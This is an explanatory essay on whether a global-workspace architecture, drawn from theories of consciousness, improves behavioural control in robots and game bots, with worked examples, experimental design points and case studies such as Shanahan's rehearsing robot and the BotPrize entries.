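# Does a conscious-like global workspace improve the control of behaviour in embodied agents?

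## What a global workspace is and what would count as functional value

A global workspace is a small shared store of information inside a mind or a machine. Many specialised processes compete to put information into it, and whatever gets in goes out to all of them at once. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that human consciousness works this way, and global workspace theory has since become one of the leading scientific theories of consciousness. Engineers have used this design in embodied agents, which are robots or simulated creatures that sense and act through a body. Some also give the agent a first-person point of view, so that it represents the world from its own position. Ordinary experiments can test whether any of this makes an agent better at judging its situation, imagining what could happen and choosing what to do, which is a separate question from whether the agent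 feels anything.

A delivery robot's microphones might pick up a crash to the left while its camera shows a pallet across the warehouse aisle ahead. Its battery is at 12 per cent, and the charging dock is down the aisle to the left. Working alone, the robot's sound program would turn it towards the noise, its vision program would steer it round the pallet, and its power program would drive it to the dock. The robot can make only one of these movements at a time. These facts also affect one another, because a fallen shelf on the left may block the short way to the dock, which matters a great deal at 12 per cent and hardly at all at 90. Before it moves, the robot therefore needs some way to decide what comes first, pass the sound program's finding to the program that plans routes, and keep that finding available while it looks again.

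Programs can share information if each is wired to every other, but with six programs that takes thirty one-way links. A workspace needs twelve, one in and one out for each program. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) treats this contrast between pairwise links and a shared hub as the core structural claim of global workspace theory. Having fewer links does not by itself give an agent better control of its behaviour, and the arguments that it should are a separate subject.

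### Baars's theatre

Baars (1997, *In the Theatre of Consciousness*) asks why consciousness has so little capacity when the brain contains an enormous number of specialised networks that run all at once and mostly without consciousness. People can hold about seven unrelated items in immediate memory, or about four if they cannot rehearse them, and they can follow only one of two stories if each ear hears a different one. Baars's answer is that the narrow conscious part gives access to all the rest. One of his examples is biofeedback. People who hear the activity of a single one of their spinal motor neurons through headphones can learn within half an hour to play drumrolls on it, without knowing how they do it. Consciousness of the result seems to be enough to recruit the unconscious networks that produce it.

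In this theory, specialists work in parallel, like the robot's programs for sound, vision and power, and their outputs compete for entry to the workspace. Baars compares the workspace to a theatre stage with a spotlight, where unconscious influences behind the scenes, such as goals and expectations, affect which actors reach the bright spot. In the robot, a sudden crash would beat the steady hum of a fan, and a low battery would raise the chances of anything that concerns the dock. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain Baars's 1988 account, an item stays in the workspace only if the specialists that receive it return positive feedback, which helps to explain why people stop noticing a signal that carries no new information.

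Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, put the limit of the workspace at one to four unrelated items per conscious moment. They suggest that this limit may be a side effect of global access, since two brain-wide broadcasts at the same time would interfere with each other, but they concede that nobody has yet explained it satisfactorily. If the small capacity is only a side effect of how brains work, a machine may be able to avoid it, and a robot with a larger capacity might do better.

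The workspace then broadcasts the winning content to every specialist, and each interprets it using the information it already has. Baars and colleagues compare this to a fire alarm, which has to reach everybody because nobody can know in advance who will need to respond. When the robot's workspace holds "crash, left, ten metres", the route planner can raise the penalty for using the left aisle, the vision program can point the camera that way, and the power program can work out whether the battery will last through a detour. The gripper program may do nothing. Any of these results can compete for the next broadcast.

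A global workspace has no central controller. In passages from his 1988 book, reproduced in the University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009), Baars likens the workspace to a classroom blackboard and a television station, and stresses that different processors can take the lead for different jobs. A decision-maker can use the workspace, much as governments use the news media, but the workspace does not itself make decisions.

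The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned the theory into a claim about the brain, the global neuronal workspace hypothesis. Its central event is ignition, which Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, describe as the sudden, coherent activation of the workspace neurons that code for one content while the others fall silent. In recordings, brain responses to perceived and unperceived stimuli typically diverge 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus appears. Dehaene (2026), in *L’ignition, une signature cérébrale de l’accès à la conscience*, acknowledges that this separation is all-or-none only as a first approximation, because an unseen stimulus can pass through nearly all the same stages more weakly and briefly. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information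 theories of consciousness*, a consortium study of 256 people, found a general lack of ignition when the stimulus disappeared, which challenges one of the hypothesis's key tenets.

### Four properties that builders can check

A theatre is hard to program. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, a group of nineteen philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers, restated several theories of consciousness as "indicator properties" that one can look for in a machine. Four of them come from global workspace theory, in order of increasing strength:

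- GWT-1, specialised modules. The system has several specialised parts that can operate in parallel. They need not run on separate hardware, and they need not be sealed off from each other's information.
- GWT-2, a limited-capacity workspace with selective attention. The workspace holds less than the modules that feed it can jointly supply. This creates a bottleneck, and some mechanism has to select what passes through.
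- GWT-3, global broadcast. Every module can take input from the workspace, including the modules that process the senses. Suppose the robot squeezed sound and vision into a narrow summary and sent the summary straight to the wheels. It would have the first two properties and lack this one, since nothing would flow back to the camera program.
- GWT-4, state-dependent attention. What enters the workspace depends on the present state of the system as well as on new input. The system can therefore query its modules one after another. With the crash already in the workspace, the robot could draw next on vision for the state of the left aisle, then on the power program for the cost of a detour.

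Butlin and colleagues illustrate the last property with a person planning a dinner party, who looks in the fridge, recalls past meals, imagines how a dish will taste and keeps the goal in mind throughout. The list does not include ignition. The attention mechanisms common in current neural networks have nothing like ignition, because they give their inputs graded weights.

Butlin and colleagues wrote the list for judging how likely a system is to be conscious, not how competent it is, and their follow-up, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), keeps to that purpose. Builders have nonetheless used the list as a specification. *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent*, for instance, describes a simulated navigating agent designed to have all four properties. But a system can meet the theory's criteria and still be very limited. According to *On the utility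 of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), a network of two peripheral neurons and a small recurrent workspace already meets the theory's functional criteria for consciousness, though nobody would trust it to control a vehicle. An agent can therefore have a complete workspace without any benefit to its behaviour.

### Access, experience and point of view

The philosopher Ned Block distinguished two of the senses of "conscious". Information is access conscious if the system can freely use it in reasoning and in the rational control of action, including speech. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, such as seeing red or feeling the pain of a burn. Butlin and colleagues regard the two as conceptually distinct and the relation between them as an open question.

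Theorists disagree about whether a workspace explains access consciousness, experience, or both. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini interpret the theory as explaining both. Dehaene and his colleague Lionel Naccache have suggested that the global availability of information is what people experience as a conscious state. Others, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes, think the theory covers access alone and leaves open why broadcast should come with any experience. An experiment on robots cannot settle this. If the warehouse robot makes better trips once its battery reading reaches every program, that is evidence about access, but not about whether the robot feels anything like hunger. Block defines access by its use in the control of action, so a workspace in a system that does nothing gives it no access consciousness in his sense. This is one reason to study workspaces in agents that act.

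A first-person perspective is another independent feature of a design. Here it means only that the agent represents the world spatially around its own position, with things near or far, ahead or behind.

  

An agent can have a self-centred perspective without a global workspace, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that records only how far each wall is from its own bumper. The reverse is also possible, as in a scheduling system that broadcasts stock levels among its modules and uses a floor plan that doesn't mark its own position. The two can also be separate in human brains. Baars and colleagues list self-centred spatial maps among the processes that can work unconsciously, with accuracy equal to or greater than that of matched conscious events. The link may still be close in people, and Baars thinks that self and consciousness need each other, but he distinguishes the observing self from the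 stage in his theatre metaphor. Some robot builders claim that a perspective has its own effect on behaviour, and that claim needs to be tested separately from the workspace.

### Functional value and how to measure it

A workspace has functional value for an agent if the agent controls its behaviour better with it than without it, given the same information, training and computation. Better control can mean completing more tasks, colliding less often, wasting less power, or maintaining performance when a sensor fails. If the conditions are not matched, the workspace agent's lead may come from something else, such as a map that only it receives, twice as much practice, or twice as many adjustable connections.

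Suppose a laboratory trains a simulated version of the warehouse robot and scores it on 100 test trips. The robot's workspace has four slots, each holding one item. The numbers that follow are invented.

The laboratory first needs a control agent that lacks the workspace and stands in for a non-conscious architecture. It should have the same sensors, the same training and about the same number of connections, with an ordinary memory of equal size in place of the workspace. Suppose the workspace agent completes 80 trips and the control agent 72. Poor tuning of the control agent could produce the same gap, so the designers have to put equal effort into both agents.

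Next the laboratory tries ablation, which means disabling one component to see what the agent can no longer do. When they block the broadcast in the trained workspace agent, its score drops from 80 to 41. This shows that the agent relied on the broadcast. It does not show that the agent does better than it would have if trained without one, because the control agent, which learned to manage without a broadcast, scores 72. To test that, the laboratory has to remove the broadcast before training and train the agent afresh. If the score had stayed at 80 after the block, the lead over the control agent would have had to come from something else in the design. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) includes a trained workspace model of this kind, which makes almost no use of its broadcast.

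A capacity sweep repeats the comparison with workspaces of different sizes. The workspace agent might lead by 74 to 58 with two slots and by 80 to 72 with four, but trail by 83 to 84 with thirty-two. That pattern would mean that the workspace helps only when memory is scarce. A score that peaked at four slots and then fell would be much better evidence that the bottleneck itself is useful. In sweeps on real agents, *Design and evaluation* found an advantage only at small sizes, and *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) cut a workspace from four slots to none.

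Luck can still produce a gap of eight trips. Training starts from random connection strengths and random experiences, both fixed by a number called the seed, so training the same design from another seed produces a somewhat different agent. Suppose five seeds give the workspace agent scores of 78, 84, 71, 88 and 79, and the control agent 74, 69, 80, 66 and 71. The averages are 80 and 72, as before. But the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary if the laboratory repeated the experiment, is about 3.7 trips, so a lead of 8 is only suggestive. A laboratory that ran one seed of each could have reported a lead of 22 for the workspace agent (88 against 66) or a lead of 9 for the control agent (80 against 71).

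## Arguments that a workspace should improve control, and the replies

Researchers who train a workspace agent and a control agent usually expect the workspace agent to perform better. Their reasons are mostly theoretical, and each faces a serious reply.

### Fewer links through a hub

The simplest argument is that modules steering one body, like those in the warehouse robot, have to share information, and pairwise links between them multiply much faster than links to a hub. With n modules, pairwise wiring takes n(n − 1)/2 two-way links, so ten modules need 45, while a hub needs ten. An eleventh module adds ten more links to the pairwise design and one to the hub. On this argument, a workspace lets an agent coordinate more specialists with the same number of links. Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, list some related engineering advantages.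 Builders can add a process without modifying the others, very different kinds of process can work together, and the system degrades gradually when single processes break down.

Counting links leaves out how large each link is. Suppose each of the ten modules outputs 100 numbers, and each link is a full grid of adjustable weights. Pairwise wiring then has 90 one-way links of 100 × 100 weights, or 900,000 weights. A workspace that holds 50 numbers needs ten links in and ten out, each with 100 × 50 weights, or 100,000. At a width of 450 numbers the two designs need the same number of weights, and a workspace wide enough for all 1,000 numbers would need 2,000,000. Most of the saving therefore depends on the workspace being narrow. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that even an arbitrarily large workspace could share information efficiently, but that would require a kind of link that uses fewer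 weights.

The reply is that a hub can become congested or fail. Pairwise links between ten modules allow 45 exchanges at once, but a workspace with one slot that serves the modules in turn gets back to each only every ten cycles. At 50 milliseconds a cycle, the warehouse robot's power program could wait half a second to report. Good selection shortens the wait for urgent items but lengthens it for the rest. Shanahan and Baars's gradual degradation applies to the loss of a specialist, whereas losing the workspace cuts every specialist off from the others. A broadcast can also spread one module's noise to all of them, as *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* found in simulated agents. Nakanishi, Baba and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis on the Functional Advantages of the Selection-Broadcast Cycle Structure*, suggest that several workspaces running in parallel might overcome the limits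 of a single central one, though each extra workspace needs more links, which reduces the saving over pairwise connections.

A modern computer handles 900,000 weights easily, so a robot with six programs has little to gain from reduced wiring. The wiring argument matters for an agent with hundreds of modules or very large signals.

### Finding what matters without checking everything

In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty with programs that reason in formal logic. Such a program needs formulae for the effects of each action and for all its non-effects, such as the fact that painting a cup does not move it. Logicians more or less solved this difficulty, known as the frame problem, in the 1990s. Philosophers also use the name for the wider question of how an agent can act on what is relevant without first going through everything that isn't.

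Daniel Dennett illustrated the frame problem with a robot that has to fetch an object from a room containing a time bomb. The object and the bomb are on the same wagon, so the robot brings out both when it pulls the wagon from the room. Its designers then build a robot that works out all the consequences of an action before moving. It proves that the walls will keep their colour, but the bomb explodes while it is working out how the wheels will turn. A third robot is designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, and the bomb explodes while it is still listing what to ignore. Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and concluded that the central processes of the mind were beyond the reach of present cognitive science.

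Shanahan and Baars think Fodor gave up too early. A large store of knowledge is no barrier in itself, since a search through a billion entries in a well-ordered tree takes about 30 steps. Their own proposal runs roughly as follows:

1. Anything an agent knows might matter to what it is doing.
2. A single central process that examines items one at a time takes too long.
3. Specialist processes can all check at once, each judging only whether its own information bears on the situation. With enough parallel hardware, adding specialists does not make the check slower.
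4. Competition for the workspace picks out the most pressing result, and the broadcast gives it to every other specialist.
5. So an agent with a workspace can use relevant knowledge from any domain without sifting through the rest.

Shanahan and Baars use analogy as their test case, because a useful analogy can come from anywhere. In a computer model called MAC/FAC, independent matchers compare the current problem with every stored case at the same time, and a selector chooses among the results. On a parallel machine, the time this takes depends on how complex the cases are, not how many there are. They concede that other parallel designs would fit MAC/FAC equally well. They put more weight on LISA, a model that retrieves cases in parallel but compares them step by step in a small working memory, as a workspace would. LISA's advantage is that it reproduces human performance more closely than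 its rivals do, which is only weak evidence that a robot would gain from the same design.

The difficulty is in the third step. Shanahan and Baars suggest in a footnote that each process could rate its own relevance, with the highest rating winning. Suppose the warehouse robot's sound program rates the crash at 0.9 and its power program rates the battery at 0.6. The architecture doesn't put the two ratings on a common scale. The power program can raise its rating after receiving the broadcast "crash, left", but only if it already treats a blocked aisle as making the battery level more urgent.

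Rivers (2018), in *Can Global Workspace Theory Solve the Frame Problem?*, objects that a workspace offers speed, access to information and a way of combining it, but not the norms by which a system could recognise what is relevant. Shanahan accepts much the same point about search in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Frame Problem*. A search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, but the mystery is how a system would work out that they were relevant in the first place. Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress here, because relevance depends on context, and recognising the context already takes a judgement of relevance. Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, denies that the right computational architecture is enough and calls for a solution that also involves the agent's body and environment. Schneider,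 in *The Central System as a Computational Engine*, is more hopeful and sketches the beginnings of a solution based on the workspace.

The argument works better as a claim about speed than as a solution to the problem of deciding what is relevant. Parallel specialists spare an agent from searching through items one by one, and the workspace passes one specialist's findings to the others. But in an agent that learns, the relevance scores have to come from training, and good scores could produce a gain that is wrongly credited to the workspace. A fair comparison would use an agent with the same specialists and scores but no broadcast.

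### Changing course in real time

Nakanishi and colleagues argue that the cycle of selecting, broadcasting and selecting again should make an agent more adaptable. They reason that the world changes while an agent acts, so nobody can fix the best order for running its modules in advance. In a workspace, any module can follow any other. With ten modules, a single loop can run any of 1,000 three-step sequences, counting those that repeat a module, while a fixed pipeline would need a large branching tree. They describe three forms of this adaptability.

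A workspace lets an agent reorder its own processing. A robot that explores a room by detecting objects and then planning a route may keep bumping into people, and the workspace lets it call a module for detecting humans partway through. The agent can also use experience to save steps. Because a memory module receives every broadcast in order, it can supply the third item of a familiar sequence when the first recurs, so the agent gets there in two cycles instead of three. It can react to interruptions too. If a touch sensor detects an object slipping from the gripper, that signal can enter the workspace at once and reach every other module.

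Nakanishi and colleagues acknowledge that their paper reports no experiments, simulations or quantitative analysis. They add that everything depends on the quality of selection, and that it is an open question whether good enough selection is practical.

A fixed pipeline is also a weak baseline. Ordinary robot software can respond to interrupts and reorder its work without a workspace, and a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself, can learn to do so. For a slipping object, a direct connection from the touch sensor to the gripper would be quicker, because the signal would not have to win a competition first. The memory shortcut is also risky, since a warehouse robot that skips the look down the left aisle saves one cycle but may drive into a fallen shelf. The hypothesis is most plausible for tasks in which the right order of steps varies in ways that designers cannot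 list beforehand. An experiment could change the task halfway through a trip and compare how often a workspace agent and a recurrent agent without a workspace fail.

### Attending to a few variables

In machine learning, a prior is an assumption that a designer builds into a learner before it sees any data. Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, proposes one based on how little a person has in mind at any moment. The agent receives an observation sₜ at time t, and a network F turns it into a large internal state:

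hₜ = F(sₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Another network, C, uses attention to pick out a few elements of that state:

cₜ = C(hₜ, cₜ₋₁, zₜ)

The small "conscious state" is cₜ, and zₜ is random noise that lets the agent try attending to different things. Bengio uses "conscious" to mean only attentive awareness and does not address felt qualities. A verifier network V(hₜ, cₜ₋ₖ) scores whether the conscious state from k steps ago is consistent with what the agent knows now. Training on these scores pushes F to represent the world in concepts that can form short, true statements. For example, predicting every pixel of a collapsing pile of blocks is extremely difficult, but predicting whether the blocks will fall off the table is often easy and may be all the agent needs.

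The 2017 paper contains no experiments, and its argument is about learning good representations. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) makes the claim about new situations when it explains why a small working memory might be useful. Its premises are that high-level facts depend on each other in small groups, a pattern known as a sparse factor graph, and that a change in the world usually starts in one or a few variables. An agent that handles a few variables at a time should therefore store its knowledge in small pieces, and in a new situation it should have to relearn only the piece that changed.

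A robot may have much less to learn if each fact depends directly on only a few others. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, so a full table of their probabilities has 1,023 independent entries. If each fact depends directly on at most two others, 40 entries are enough, and a change in how one fact depends on the others affects at most four of them. After the warehouse floor is polished, the robot would have to relearn only its braking distance.

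This depends on the agent having found the right variables. New lighting might alter almost all of the camera program's output, and the change is small only for an agent that represents lighting as a single variable. Bengio also admits that nobody knows how best to train the attention. A network rewarded only for accurate prediction would attend to whatever is trivially predictable, such as the ceiling staying in place. He thinks the agent's ordinary reward should eventually be enough to train the attention.

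Another objection is that this argument supports a bottleneck but not the broadcast in a global workspace. An agent could attend to a few variables without sending them back to every module. Evidence for narrow attention, such as tests of the planning agent in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), would therefore not show whether broadcast is useful.

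### Whether experience does any of the work

These arguments are all about access to information, but Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry (2022), in *Consciousness matters*, argue that experience itself has a function. They reject epiphenomenalism, the view that experience exists but causes nothing. The biologist Thomas Huxley compared consciousness to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which has no influence on the engine.

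Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry argue that experiences have value for the one who has them. Eating a meal, even an unpalatable hospital meal, has a value that an intravenous drip lacks, although both restore the same nutrients. Most people would also refuse a reward for becoming a zombie, in the philosophers' sense of a being that functions exactly as they do but feels nothing. Because things with value typically guide behaviour, Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry conclude that experience does too, and so has a function. They add that felt value might serve as a mental currency that lets an agent compare very different things on one scale.

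Ned Block warned in 1995 that theorists find a function for access consciousness, such as reasoning or the control of action, and then wrongly credit it to experience. The warning applies directly to workspace agents, since Shanahan (2005) treats the systems capable of access consciousness as roughly those that have a global workspace. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry reply that Block's distinction between access and experience is misleading because it separates function from experience at the outset, and that two concepts can refer to one thing.

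That is a fair warning against assuming the two are separate, but it doesn't show that they are the same. The zombie example supports their conclusion only weakly, because the zombie keeps all its abilities by stipulation. People who refuse the offer show that they value experience, but in the story losing it would change nothing they do. The food example has a similar problem. A programmer could give a simulated slug one reward for calories and another for taste. The slug would sometimes choose food that tasted better but had fewer calories, and nobody would suppose that it felt anything. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry would say that such rewards have no value for the slug itself, and they may be right, but its choices would look the same either way.

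They describe their case as mostly discussion and informed speculation. *The value of consciousness* (2025) develops it further by describing organisms that act for their own reasons, sometimes at the risk of their own existence. Even if all this is true of people, it gives a robot's workspace no advantage unless the workspace also produces experience, which is disputed. The idea of a common currency is easier to use, because a designer can rate a low battery, a loud crash and a late delivery on one scale and see whether the robot chooses better.

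### What behaviour alone cannot show

A more general objection comes from Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*. Their target is any theory that identifies consciousness with a particular causal structure, such as feedback loops. A feedforward network passes activity in one direction only, without the loops of a recurrent one. Given enough neurons, either kind can approximate any input-output function to any accuracy. One way to convert a recurrent network is to lay copies of it end to end, one for each time step, so that each copy feeds the next. Doerig and colleagues call this unfolding, and they argue from four premises:

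1. Science tests theories of consciousness with physical measurements, which rely on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent system there is a feedforward system with the same input-output behaviour.
3. No experiment can distinguish the two unless it examines their internal workings.
4. Brain activity cannot serve as an indicator of consciousness in advance, because its link to consciousness is what the theories are supposed to explain.

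The conclusion of the unfolding argument is that causal structure theories of consciousness are either false or untestable. Critics reject the fourth premise. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer several other criticisms in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. Only the second and third premises matter for the control of behaviour. If a recurrent workspace agent completes 80 of 100 trips, some feedforward network could complete the same 80, so we cannot conclude from the score that the agent needed its workspace.

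Doerig and colleagues do not direct their argument at global workspace theory, because they consider it a theory about functions. They describe a feedforward workspace in which each layer copies the current contents to the next, and other processes can read those contents at any layer. Unfolding a workspace in this way removes the recurrence but keeps the broadcast. The objection still holds, because the approximation theorems also apply to plain networks with no recognisable workspace.

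The usual answer is that a workspace helps by using fewer resources. Doerig and colleagues themselves note that feedforward networks generally need many more neurons than equivalent recurrent ones, and they suggest that brains are recurrent because they have to fit inside a skull. A robot is similarly limited by its on-board computer and battery.

A recurrent network can need far fewer neurons than an equivalent feedforward one. A recurrent network of 50 neurons that runs for 20 steps unfolds into a feedforward network of 1,000 neurons. A warehouse robot that makes ten decisions a second over an eight-hour shift takes 288,000 steps, which unfold into 14.4 million neurons. A feedforward network given only the last few seconds of input would be smaller, but the robot would then forget a crash it heard a minute ago. The number of separate weights need not grow, because the unfolded copies of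 the network can share them. However, Doerig and colleagues point out that feedforward networks are more efficient at recognising images, and that both kinds have reached superhuman scores in Atari video games.

Speed is a weaker argument for a workspace. A recurrent network that runs for 20 steps unfolds into a feedforward network with 20 layers, so neither is obviously faster. A workspace that admits one item per cycle may also be slower than direct connections.

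There is a better argument that a workspace could reduce the data an agent needs. The theorems guarantee that a suitable feedforward network exists, but not that training will find it, let alone within a given amount of practice. An agent whose structure suits its task could learn from far fewer trips, which is what Bengio's prior is meant to achieve.

But these savings come mainly from recurrence, and any ordinary recurrent network has them too. An efficiency argument for the workspace therefore requires a comparison with a matched recurrent control agent. If the argument is right, the workspace agent's lead should be largest when memory or training is scarce and shrink as both grow. The sweeps in *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent* found an advantage only at small sizes, which fits that prediction for memory. A similar test for data would record both agents' scores throughout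 training, since two agents that both finish at 80 trips may have needed 10,000 and 30,000 practice runs to get there.

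## Hand-built agents that rehearse and evaluate actions in a workspace

The first embodied agents with a global workspace learned little about how to use it. Their designers chose the modules, connected them to the workspace by hand and wrote the rules for what enters it. Some programs without bodies already worked this way, such as Stan Franklin's IDA, which matched US Navy sailors with new postings. Shanahan (2005), in *Consciousness, Emotion, and Imagination*, was the first to put the design into a robot. Over the next fifteen years, other designers used it in video game characters and simulated explorers.

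### A robot that rehearses its turns

Shanahan (2006) describes the same robot more fully in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*. The design combines global workspace theory with the simulation hypothesis of Rodney Cotterill and Germund Hesslow, according to which thinking consists of perceiving and acting internally, without moving. The robot, a computer-simulated two-wheeled Khepera, stands among a green, a red and a blue cylinder. Its camera sees only the cylinder straight ahead, which is green at the start. A right turn would bring the red cylinder into view, and a left turn the blue one. The controller treats red as bad and blue as good.

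The controller has an outer loop, which runs from the camera to the wheels, and an inner loop. Each of three motor areas can recommend an action for the current image, and each recommendation has a salience, which measures how strongly the action is recommended. The controller selects the most salient action but vetoes its execution until its salience passes a threshold, which gives the inner loop time to work.

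In the inner loop, the workspace sends its current image to three association areas at once. Each has a partner area that predicts the image the camera would show after a particular action. The predictions compete, and the winner becomes the next image in the workspace. Two small groups of neurons, labelled "reward" and "punish", respond to the images in the workspace and raise or lower the salience of the selected action. The controller has almost 40,000 neurons and more than three million connections. Each neuron works as a small lookup table that compares its input with stored patterns and outputs the entry for the closest match.

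Shanahan traces one decision through this system, counting time in update cycles:

1. At cycle 4 the controller has registered the green cylinder. One motor area recommends turning right and another recommends turning left. The right turn has the higher salience, so it becomes the selected action, under veto.
2. At cycle 7 the green image is in the workspace and reaches all three association areas. One area links green with red, the result of a right turn. Another links green with blue, the result of a left turn.
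3. At cycle 8 a red image fills the workspace, although the robot has not moved and its camera still shows green.
4. By cycle 11 the red image has activated the "punish" neurons, and the salience of the right turn is falling. At cycle 13 the left turn becomes the selected action.
5. At cycle 16 the green image is back in the workspace, and the rehearsal starts again.
6. At cycle 20 a blue image fills the workspace. The "reward" neurons raise the salience of the left turn, and at cycle 22 the veto ends.
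7. At cycle 23 the robot turns left until it sees the blue cylinder.

The decision took about 17 seconds, because each cycle lasted 750 milliseconds on a 2.5 GHz Pentium 4 that was also running the simulated world. Shanahan expected faster hardware to let the robot run in real time.

In this episode the robot imagines the result of an action, appraises the imagined image and changes its choice. This demonstrates imagination in a workspace agent, but Shanahan ran no control agent. He compares the robot only with a description of a purely reactive one, which would have turned right at once and ended up facing the red cylinder. He also reports no success rate, only this one episode from what he calls a typical run.

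Before each run, a training script also supplied everything the robot knew: the actions each motor area would recommend for green, their starting salience, the image that would follow each turn, and the values of red and blue. The robot therefore did not have to learn that red lay to the right. A designer could have used the same script to give the left turn the higher salience, and the reactive robot would then have chosen correctly without rehearsal.

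Rehearsal is more useful when values change after training. Shanahan compares the robot's situation to a 1949 experiment by Edward Tolman and Henry Gleitman, in which rats first found equal rewards at both ends of a maze and then received shocks at one end. The rats later acted as if they could think ahead. A rehearsing robot could do something similar if a single entry, the value of red, were changed. A reactive robot would need a new salience in every situation that leads to red. Shanahan could have tested this advantage by reversing the values of the cylinders after training and running both robots, but he did not report such a test.

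It is also unclear how much the workspace adds to the rehearsal. An agent needs a prediction, a value and a veto to rehearse, and a designer could connect each predicting area directly to the "reward" and "punish" neurons without any broadcast. This might have been quicker in the cylinder episode. Both predictions follow from the same green image, which reached the association areas at cycle 7, but blue did not enter the workspace until cycle 20, nearly ten seconds later, because the controller considered one action at a time.

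The broadcast could still help with longer plans. A predicted image goes to every association area, so any of them can supply the next prediction, and the controller can string together actions that different areas recommend. Shanahan recorded such chains after giving the circuit arbitrary associations between coloured shapes and no camera input. The circuit settled into one stable pattern after another, with bursts of change in between. During the stable periods, the images in the association areas matched the workspace image, which showed that the broadcast had reached them. But the choice between cylinders required only one step of lookahead, so it gives no evidence that longer chains improve decisions.

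Shanahan acknowledges that, compared with a conventional planning program, the robot ignores large parts of the space of possible plans and can backtrack only crudely. It also has no good way to represent incomplete information, for example that a hidden cylinder is either red or blue. The robot uses its workspace only for deliberation, not for putting together quick responses to new situations, which is the use that matters most for the frame problem. Shanahan puts words such as "imagines" and "emotional" in quotation marks when applying them to the robot, partly because its world is so limited.

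### Game characters that try to pass for human

The next workspace agents faced a harder environment and human judges. Unreal Tournament 2004 is a shooting game in which players fight each other in a three-dimensional arena. Philip Hingston, a computer scientist, used it for the BotPrize, a contest in which judges play against characters controlled by either a person or a program, known as a bot. As UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012) explains, players use a "judging gun" to tag their opponents as human or bot. A character's humanness is the percentage of judgements in which it is tagged as human. The contest is a version of the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, with movement and fighting in place of conversation.

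Raúl Arrabales and Jorge Muñoz of Carlos III University of Madrid entered a bot based on global workspace theory in the 2009 contest, but did not finish among the first five. Softpedia quoted Arrabales as saying they had run out of time because he was still converting the architecture he used in real robots. A new version, CC-Bot2, won the 2010 prize for the most human-like bot.

*The awakening of conscious bots*, by Arrabales and Muñoz, describes CC-Bot2, whose architecture, CERA-CRANIUM, has two connected workspaces. Small programs called specialised processors compete in each workspace, and a higher layer sets the terms of the competition. Most game bots only have to decide what to do next. Arrabales and Muñoz think that a human-like bot must also decide what to perceive next, and that it cannot choose its actions properly otherwise.

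Suppose an enemy starts shooting at the bot. In the lower workspace, one processor detects that the bot's health is falling, and another combines this with the sight of an armed player to produce the percept "enemy detected". The percept goes to a processor in the upper workspace that chooses whom to shoot. Its output returns to the lower workspace, where one processor aims and fires while another generates movements to dodge the bullets. Dodging has a higher priority than the bot's default random wandering, so the bot usually dodges.

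The higher layer influences which action the bot performs through what Arrabales and Muñoz call the active context, which is roughly where the bot's attention is in space and time. If the context points to the left, "shoot to the left" is more active than "shoot to the right", and the bot performs only the most active action in each cycle. New options compete with the current action in every cycle, so the bot can interrupt it for a better one.

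CC-Bot2 is therefore an example of action selection. Arrabales and Muñoz write that the bot still lacked emotions, episodic memory, several kinds of learning and a model of the self. None of the sixteen processors they describe simulates an action before the bot performs it, so the bot doesn't rehearse actions as Shanahan's robot does.

CC-Bot2 won in 2010 with a humanness score of 31.8 per cent, which Arrabales and Muñoz point out was well short of the 50 per cent it needed to pass the test. Its nearest rivals were UT^2 with 27.3 per cent, ICE-2010 with 23.3 per cent, Discordia with 17.8 per cent and w00t with 9.3 per cent. The human players scored between 35.5 and 80 per cent. The game's built-in bot, which has no workspace and was not competing for the prize, scored higher than CC-Bot2, at 35.4 per cent.

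The gap between first and second place was also small. The scores match 14 and 12 votes out of 44, or 7 and 6 out of 22, so one or two votes may have decided the contest.

Zafeirios Fountas, David Gamez and Andreas Fidjeland at Imperial College London built NeuroBot, which used a workspace made of simulated neurons that communicate in spikes, as biological neurons do. In their 2011 paper, *A Neuronal Global Workspace for Human-like Control of a Computer Game Character*, they describe it as the first neural workspace to control a body in a changing environment in real time. The workspace has four layers of neurons that hold the same information and pass it to one another, so the information persists for a while as a kind of working memory. Each layer has separate areas for the bot's current movements, the movements it should make, its surroundings, and internal states such as its health.

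NeuroBot also has a self-centred perspective. The game gives a bot the positions of enemies and objects as coordinates on a fixed map, and the designers convert these into distances and directions relative to the bot. A row of neurons represents the full circle around it, from behind on the left to behind on the right. For example, strong firing in the neurons for "left" might mean that a wall is close on that side. Fountas and colleagues do not test the effect of this perspective separately.

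The behaviour modules compete through their salience. The shooting module, for example, takes the direction of a nearby enemy from the workspace and produces a firing direction and a pattern of activity that represents its urgency. If this pattern enters the workspace, the broadcast excites a layer of neurons in the module, and the bot fires once their activity passes a threshold. Other modules receive the same broadcast, but the workspace allows only one module at a time to control movement.

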